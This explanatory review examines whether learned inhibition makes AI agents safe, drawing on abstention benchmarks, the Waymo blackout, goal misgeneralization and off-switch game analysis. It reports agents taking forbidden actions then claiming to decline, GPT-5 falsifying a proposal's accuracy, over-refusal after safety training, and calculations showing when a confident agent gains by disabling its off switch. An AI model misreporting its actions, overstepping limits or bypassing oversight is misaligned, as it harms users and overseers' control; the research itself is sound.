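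Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o, the oldest closed model in the test, came last with 33.0%. All 17 models were available by May 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. Each model tried each task only once, so its score has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way.

Models with similar paired scores can behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and abstained correctly in 65.4% of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 acted correctly in 76.5% and abstained correctly in 79.0%, and was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. A company choosing between them for work with irreversible actions would learn little from the paired score alone.

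### Ability and restraint

Liu and colleagues conclude that better general ability won't produce restraint by itself. On average, the models got 80.6% of the tasks that called for action right and 59.1% of those that called for abstaining. They got both tasks in a pair right slightly less often than the roughly 48% expected if success at one were unrelated to success at the other. Within a given model, success on the two tasks had a weak negative correlation, averaging −0.10.

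Changes between generations of models also suggest that companies' training choices matter more than ability. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at abstaining, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while GPT-5 and the newer DeepSeek model improved at acting but got worse at abstaining. However, the test measures ability only by whether an agent took the required actions and responded as if it had done the task, not by how well it did the work.

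The models were also no more careful when their actions would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of those tasks and in 61.8% of the tasks that only required information. An agent that followed the stopping rule would be more cautious about deleting a file than about writing a summary, because it can correct the summary. The test doesn't separate reversible changes from irreversible ones, so a model could still be more careful only when a change is irreversible.

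Other researchers studied the problem in different ways at about the same time. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Han Luo, Bingbing Wen and Lucy Lu Wang, who altered existing tests of web shopping, command-line work and question answering so that some tasks became impossible. They measured whether agents stopped and how quickly. Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether coding agents leave a program alone when somebody has already fixed the reported bug. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's checkpoint acts just before a tool call, the last moment when stopping can prevent the change.

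### Abstaining after the fact

In tasks where an agent should have abstained, its actions may not match what it tells the user. Liu and colleagues sorted the results of these tasks by whether the agent took a forbidden action and whether it told the user it was declining or needed clarification.

| | Said it was abstaining | Did not say so |
|---|---|---|
| Took no forbidden action | 59.9% | 17.8% |
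| Acted | 2.6% | 19.7% |

Only the first cell counts as success. The 2.6% are belated abstentions, in which the agent acts and then says it has declined or can't proceed. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each sent an unauthorized $500 payment after acknowledging that the tool for verifying it was missing. These two models abstained belatedly in roughly one in ten tasks where they could have changed something but should not have.

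In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million. They failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. A test that checked only the final balance would have recorded no harm, even though the models had shown no restraint.

Belated abstention is rare compared with going ahead, but the same action can do more damage because a user who reads that the agent declined has no reason to check for a canceled booking or restore a deleted folder while that is still possible.

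The scoring treats every forbidden change as final. If the folder agent moved a folder, saw a warning and put the folder back, it would fail, just as if it had deleted everything. That standard suits the flight, but it gives an agent no credit for halting in a good state. Also, nothing in the sandboxes changes except through the agent's own actions. In a real office, somebody might start using a folder after the agent checks it but before the agent deletes it.

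### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent can stop partway through a task, ask for missing information and then carry on. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 tasks, half in programming and half in writing database queries. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task. One database task, for example, involves "quick" pit stops in motor racing but doesn't define "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague revealed a fact only when the agent asked for it.

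An agent can find many of these gaps only by looking at the data or the code. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the gaps when it could explore, but 11% when it had to ask its questions from the description alone. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the facts and then when it had to ask for them.

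| Model | Database, all facts | Database, must ask | Programming, all facts | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is large partly because an agent must fill every gap to pass. If an agent has a 61% chance of filling each of four gaps, it fills all four in about 14% of attempts and has about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's result on the database tasks, so the model's low pass rate is compatible with asking about most of the gaps. The two GPT models uncovered fewer than a quarter of the gaps in those tasks and usually went ahead on a guess.

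To discourage agents from asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues also scored the questions. Precision P is the share of questions that address a real gap, recall R is the share of gaps the agent uncovers, and the score is

2PR / (P + R)

If an agent asks 50 questions and only four are relevant, each uncovering one of five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so it scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the database tasks, 57.5%, but scored only 29.9% on the programming tasks, where about three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant.

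Training can improve this. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.3 for each question that uncovered a gap and −0.1 for each that didn't, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it had uncovered. Even without the final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of uncovering a gap. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved performance on programming tasks, and vice versa. The test included only 30 tasks of each kind.

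The reward doesn't depend on the consequences of a wrong guess. That is reasonable for a query that somebody can run again, but an agent that deletes files should ask even when a useful answer is much less likely. Every task in the set also leaves out information, so the results don't show whether the trained model would ask unnecessary questions when a task is complete.

### When standing still is dangerous

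On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes request a "confirmation check" from remote staff before crossing. That evening the cars sent so many requests that a backlog built up. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) repeats the account of the requests from the company's statement, so it isn't independent confirmation.

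In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explains why the backlog mattered. A car that has asked for confirmation waits until somebody answers, which works when answers come quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Few cars wait long if 15 requests arrive each minute, but if 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait more than seven minutes.

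Requests at dark signals are likely to come in such bursts, because one power cut darkens the signals for many cars at the same time. A rule that is sensible for one car can therefore fail when hundreds follow it at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford Law School, some of the stopped cars were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

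Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the figure overstates how often cars waited at dark signals. The company's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

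A stopped car can still do serious harm. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a Waymo representative saying that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Waymo cars also held up public transit seven times, once for 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four such incidents.

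The city doesn't say why the car that delayed the ambulance had stopped, so it may not have stopped to request confirmation. The case still shows that stopping is not a safe fallback everywhere. Halting in a traffic lane is like leaving the folder where nobody can find it, while pulling over is like putting it back. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after requests had begun to surge, and directed its cars to pull over and park. Incident reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., which suggests that the late decision to stop the whole fleet took time to have an effect.

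Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they send fewer requests, and it has set up an alert for sudden increases in requests. These changes address one source of doubt, but *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes another. In November 2026, several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. Stopping before deep water may well have been right for a single car. Waymo again paused its service in the city.

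### Telling people about the halt

In the folder example, halting after the move was worth −2 if the agent said nothing and −0.5 if it told the owner, who could then find the folder. Staying silent was also the failure in 17.8% of cases in Liu and colleagues' results, where the agent did nothing wrong but never said it was abstaining. For one model, Kimi K2.5, the share was 37.6%. A user might assume such an agent had finished, start a long job overnight, and find in the morning that the disk had been full all along.

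An agent could get better at avoiding forbidden actions without getting better at reporting what it left undone, so a developer has to measure the two separately.

In San Francisco, anyone nearby could see that a car had stopped, but emergency workers also needed to know when it would move. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologized at a later city hearing and said that the surge in its cars' requests for help had also delayed answers on the hotline.

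SFMTA has asked the regulator to make public the number, length and location of such stops. Waymo had voluntarily disclosed its totals but not the times and places, so the city can't work out which stops blocked a fire station or a transit line.

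## Does learned inhibition make an agent safe? The argument premise by premise

An agent prevents harm if it halts before an irreversible action, leaves things in good order and tells somebody. To conclude that an agent is safer because it has learned to hold back when unsure, we have to accept five premises:

1. A warning signal, such as rising uncertainty or predicted punishment, appears before the agent does something harmful.
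2. The agent acts on the signal.
3. Holding back does no harm of its own.
4. The inhibition survives further training.
5. Holding back does not stop the agent from learning what is dangerous.

Weaknesses in these premises compound. If a warning precedes 80% of harmful actions and the agent heeds 80% of those warnings, it prevents only 64% of the harmful actions, and stopping may itself do damage in some of those cases.

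### Confident mistakes

An imperfect warning can still be useful. Suppose the folder agent considers 1,000 folders, 30 of which are not duplicates. If it deletes them all, it earns 970 − 30 × 20 = 370. If it instead leaves alone the folders it doubts, and these are 24 of the 30 and 97 of the 970 real duplicates, it makes 873 correct deletions and six wrong ones, and earns 873 − 120 = 753. But if it doubts 10% of each kind, it makes 27 wrong deletions and earns 333, which is less than it earns by deleting everything.

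An agent that has learned the wrong goal can be in this position. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which it earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent jumped over it and kept running. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

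The agent could ask for help from a mentor, a second agent trained on the new levels. Trinh and colleagues tried five rules that made the agent ask when it was unsure which action to take, for example when even its most probable action had a low probability. Over 1,000 levels, every rule did better than no help. But the agent mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five rules.

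To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies for asking directly on the new levels, which a designer could not normally do. The first received the game screen as input, and it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The second received only the agent's internal representation of the screen. It asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), having learned to ask near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent did not represent the coin at all, since running right had always been enough. If so, no rule based on the agent's uncertainty could have responded to the coin.

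This result came from one game and one training algorithm, and an agent trained on more varied material might represent more of what matters. But confident error also occurs outside the coin game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit several places in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When researchers gave it a partner that visited the places in the worst order, it kept following, even though it received its past rewards as an input and so had evidence of its mistake. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues more generally that low uncertainty may only reflect "confidence conditioned on an impoverished model of what matters".

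Language models can state their confidence in words, which might serve as a warning signal. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what these statements measure. A model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing what would come next. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

Kumaran measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% if the ratings were unrelated to correctness. Across four models and two sets of questions, the figure was 51% to 68% for the stated ratings and 62% to 80% for a score calculated from the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. The stated ratings were typically 13 to 20 percentage points better at predicting whether the model would later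 stand by its answer. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer.

A designer can therefore get a better warning from the answer probabilities than from asking the model how sure it is. Lin and colleagues found that, in longer tasks, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

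Another way to address confident error is to make the agent hold back even without evidence of danger. The pessimistic agents of Cohen and Hutter and of Ebtekar and Cohen do this before anything unprecedented. But if an agent can't see the coin, it can't tell that the coin's new position is unprecedented.

### Warnings that go unused

The second premise fails if an agent has a warning and goes ahead anyway. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested models that plan a robot's movements from a photograph and an instruction. All 6,069 instructions were ones the robot should not simply carry out, such as "Give me the rubber duck" when there is no duck. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained from 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, abstained from 16.5%.

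The models often detected missing objects, but abstained only 2.6% of the time when several objects fitted the description. Yeke and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's failures, and the largest group was 964 cases in which it picked one of the possible targets without asking. Giving the model more time to reason made it abstain less.

This test doesn't show whether the models were unsure. Lin and colleagues point out that a model may produce a useful uncertainty signal that its policy fails to use, so better uncertainty estimates would not necessarily help. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the signal and its use separately. They gave models questions that lacked a necessary fact and had another language model judge from the reasoning whether the first had detected the omission.

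| Model, after ordinary reinforcement learning on such questions | Noticed the gap | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 77.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.7% | 52.7% |

If the models abstained only on questions they had identified as incomplete, they still answered nearly one in five of those questions. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning models often gave definite answers after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

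The models in Kumaran's experiment acted on internal signals. In one of them, Gemma 4, changing the model's internal state along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often it later abstained. But the signal most closely related to the model's decisions was not the one that best tracked its mistakes.

Computer-use agents also proceed when a request is ambiguous. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asked GPT-5 to make sure a proposal would be accepted. The agent deleted the section on weaknesses and changed the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%.

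A warning can also get lost between two parts of a system. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a tentative judgment becomes a fixed action or a filled-in field when one program passes it to another. For example, one program might estimate a 0.85 probability that a folder is a duplicate, then add the folder to a list without recording the probability. A second program might delete everything on the list, with no way to detect that the match was uncertain.

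Getting a model to act on a warning it already has is easier than supplying a missing one. When Yeke and colleagues added instructions presenting abstention as a valid response, the abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for the robot model and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But a model that refused everything would have scored 100%, so these figures can't show whether the prompted models would still carry out ordinary instructions.

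Gu and colleagues instead trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. The reward also penalized abstaining on answerable questions. After this training, the models abstained in nearly all the cases where they had detected a gap, so the remaining failures are mostly cases where they didn't detect one.

### When holding back has a price

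The third premise is often close to true for a model that answers questions. Gu and colleagues argue that in medicine, an answer based on incomplete evidence can do more harm than a refusal. The premise is less often true for agents that act in the world. For example, stalled Waymo cars have obstructed emergency vehicles.

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, argues that uncertainty does not always justify stopping. A slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the agent can reverse it, but the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if it can't. Even when the action is irreversible, inaction can be the worse choice. If the folder has an 85% chance of being a duplicate and a server crash counts as a loss of 5, leaving the folder alone is worse than deleting it when the full disk has more than a 43% chance of causing a crash.

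Attackers can also exploit an agent's caution by planting text where the agent will read it, which can make it refuse safe tasks, according to *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026).

An agent that has learned when to stop still needs a safe place to stop, which its designers have to provide. The agent also has to learn when that place is available.

### Erosion and over-refusal

Developers usually keep training a model after it has learned to hold back, and the further training can undo that restraint. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on competition mathematics. In the ordinary version of the training, a correct answer scored 1 and anything else scored 0. This could reduce the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions by more than 80%.

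A second version replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" scored 1. The table shows the results for unanswerable mathematics problems and for AMC 23, the set of ordinary problems on which accuracy fell most.

| Model | Declined, ordinary training | Declined, with 10% unanswerable | AMC accuracy, ordinary training | AMC accuracy, with 10% unanswerable |
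|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 73% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2% | 90% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 75% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% | 1% | 57% | 47% |

Adding unanswerable problems to the training restored abstention in the three larger models but not in the smallest. Accuracy fell by at most five points on four of the five test sets, and the fifth, AMC 23, has only 40 problems. Abstention also carried over to other subjects. After this training, which used only mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1% after ordinary training.

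*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that giving no reward for abstaining selects against it on all training problems, including those the model has no good basis for answering. This fits the results of *AbstentionBench*, in which Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in the two pairs of models they compared. In Tülu 3, whose developers released a model from each stage of training, only the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention.

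The remedy that Shi and colleagues tested sets a particular standard of caution. Let u be the chance that a question is unanswerable, and q the chance of answering correctly if it isn't. Declining earns u and answering earns (1 − u)q, so declining is better only when

u > q/(1 + q)

At q = 0.9, the model should answer unless there is more than a 47% chance that the question is unanswerable. That threshold may suit a mathematics exercise, but a folder agent with a penalty of 20 has to stop at a much lower one, so its developers would need to train it with the stakes of its own task.

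Training can weaken inhibition even when it contains nothing about refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models that had learned to refuse harmful requests lost much of that ability after further training on harmless examples, sometimes as few as 100. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, and adapts methods designed to prevent it.

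Refusing a harmful request is different from holding back under uncertainty, so these results are only indirect evidence about the folder agent, though the two may be connected. According to *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), some components of a model carry information about both hallucination and refusal, so training a model to hallucinate less can weaken its refusals. A developer who improves one kind of restraint could damage another and not notice unless they test for it.

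Inhibition can also spread to harmless actions. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training led models to refuse more than 20% of requests that only looked harmful. The paper's explanation is that training on one prompt also changes the response to similar prompts, and the more alike two prompts are to the model, the larger the change. A folder agent penalized for deleting family photographs might similarly start to leave alone every folder that contains images, even if they are only temporary thumbnails.

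Neither outcome is inevitable. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) trained versions of a model to judge whether evidence supports a claim. In all 40 rated cases where the argument was flawed, one version held back and named the specific flaw. It wrongly refused 3 of 281 valid claims. Another version refused 91.1% of the valid claims. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), abstention and accuracy both improved during reinforcement learning that rewarded both.

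However, the same training method can have very different effects on different models. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) trained three models on pairs of better and worse responses to teach them to decline questions they couldn't answer from an image. Afterward, the models declined 31%, 40% and 89% of such questions.

These results support the weaker premise that inhibition can survive further training if the training keeps rewarding it where it is appropriate and penalizing it where it isn't. A developer would have to check for both loss of inhibition and over-refusal after each round of training, because a model can also start refusing everything while its average reward rises.

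### Learning about danger without causing it

The fifth premise is false for Dayan and Huys's learner, which stopped before it could find out how bad a thought was, and for the agents that crashed once they lost their safety filter. The collapse into refusal adds another problem because, as Che and colleagues note, a model that has almost stopped answering gets almost no signal that could make its answers more accurate.

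The agent can still learn from the cases it held back on if somebody else supplies the outcome. In the example with 1,000 folders, the agent left 121 alone, 24 of which were not duplicates. If the owner checks 12 of the 121, at a penalty of 0.1 each, the agent learns of two or three real dangers and nine or ten false alarms without destroying anything.

This corrects the agent's estimates only where it already has doubts. Its six confident mistakes are among the 879 folders it decides to delete. If the owner checks 12 of those folders before the agent deletes them, the chance of finding at least one mistake is about 8%. Finding confident mistakes therefore takes many more checks, or some other way to pick out suspicious cases.

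### Uncertainty about the goal

So far the agent has been unsure about facts, such as whether a folder is a duplicate. It might have a better reason to hold back if it were unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this with a robot that serves a person but does not know exactly what the person values. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch. The person then gets a utility of U, which may be positive or negative.
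- It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The person then either lets it act or switches it off.

Suppose a folder contains old drafts, and the agent is 97% sure that the owner no longer wants them. The stakes are the same as for the duplicate folder, so acting at once is again worth 0.37. An owner who always chooses correctly would stop the deletion only if the drafts were still wanted, so waiting is worth 0.97. The agent therefore gains 0.60 by leaving its off switch alone.

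Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse for the agent than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks its plan could be either good or bad. This result requires the agent to treat the person's decision as evidence about what the person wants. If the agent expected the switch to go off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 0.37, and the agent would prefer to disable the switch.

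This motive differs from Pavlovian inhibition and from an ordinary penalty. The agent accepts being stopped because it takes this as evidence that the action was wrong. It doesn't need a separate fear of harm or a rule against touching the switch.

The agent has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain of the goal. The table shows how much the agent gains by waiting instead of acting, first with an owner who never makes a mistake and then with one who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

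| Agent's confidence that the owner doesn't want the drafts | Gain from waiting, perfect owner | Gain from waiting, owner wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.05 |

With the imperfect owner, the agent prefers to bypass the off switch once it is more than about 99.7% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that an agent that is certain of the person's preferences will reliably defer only to someone perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly shows that an agent dealing with an imperfect person will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

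An agent can reasonably defer less as it grows more confident, if its confidence is justified. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But an agent can be 99.9% sure and wrong, as the CoinRun agent was wrong about its goal. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that the owner doesn't want the drafts, but the true chance is 85%. The agent expects to gain 0.03 by bypassing the owner. Acting is actually worth −2.15, while waiting for an owner who errs 5% of the time would have been worth 0.66. In the off-switch game, then, the problem of confident error remains, but the error is about the goal rather than the facts.

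A designer can't solve this by making the agent permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They recommend representing the uncertainty accurately, which is difficult for the same reasons as the first premise.

The result also depends on what information the agent has or can get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information about the person's preferences may have reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that private information can have a similar effect even when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose an agent is considering deleting a folder called "Photos". It has read every file and found only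 copies, but the owner sees only the name and would forbid the deletion. If the agent can't pass on what it knows, deleting the folder without waiting for approval may be better by the owner's standards.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the agent in the game is already trying to serve the person. Nobody has a reliable way to give an agent that aim, and an agent with a different goal would have no reason to treat the person's decision as evidence about that goal.

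Some researchers therefore look for deference that doesn't depend on the agent being uncertain about its goal. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Nayebi's 2025 framework, which ranks some objectives strictly above others and provably meets several criteria for accepting shutdown and correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for an agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs, which would have no reason to resist being switched off. Under either design, the agent could become certain of its goal without losing its reason to accept shutdown.

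### Learned and imposed inhibition compared

A designer can also inhibit an agent from outside, with software that blocks an action regardless of what the agent concludes. The table compares learned and external inhibition on each premise.

| Premise | Learned inhibition | Imposed inhibition | Stronger approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning precedes the harm | Can cover cases nobody foresaw, but misses confident mistakes | Needs no doubt in the agent, but covers only what its rules and sensors can recognize | Imposed for foreseeable harm, learned for the rest |
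| The agent acts on it | Often fails without special prompting or training | Holds as long as the agent can't get around the block | Imposed |
| Holding back is harmless | Can adapt to the situation if training covered it | Stops the agent in the same way everywhere unless the rule lists exceptions | Neither, without a safe fallback |
| It survives further training | Can erode or spread | Stays in place, though the agent may learn to evade it | Imposed |
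| The agent still learns about danger | Yes, if it checks, asks or gets feedback | Not from the block alone, but penalties for corrections help | Learned, with feedback |

Imposed inhibition does better where learned inhibition depends on the agent's training or judgment. The main weakness of imposed inhibition is that somebody has to foresee the danger, or at least the kind of action that could cause it.

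A learned signal can be combined with an imposed rule. Che and colleagues train a model to report its confidence and apply a fixed threshold only after training. The agent can't override its own low-confidence warning, and further training can't move the threshold. But further training could still distort the confidence reports, and the threshold doesn't catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

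Capability gating can reduce the worst possible harm when an agent's step-by-step confidence is unreliable. As Lin and colleagues describe it, a designer grants or withholds whole classes of irreversible operations before the agent starts, based on how risky they are. For example, a designer could let the folder agent move files to the trash but not empty it. An agent that mistook a link for a folder would still move the wrong files, but the owner could get them back.
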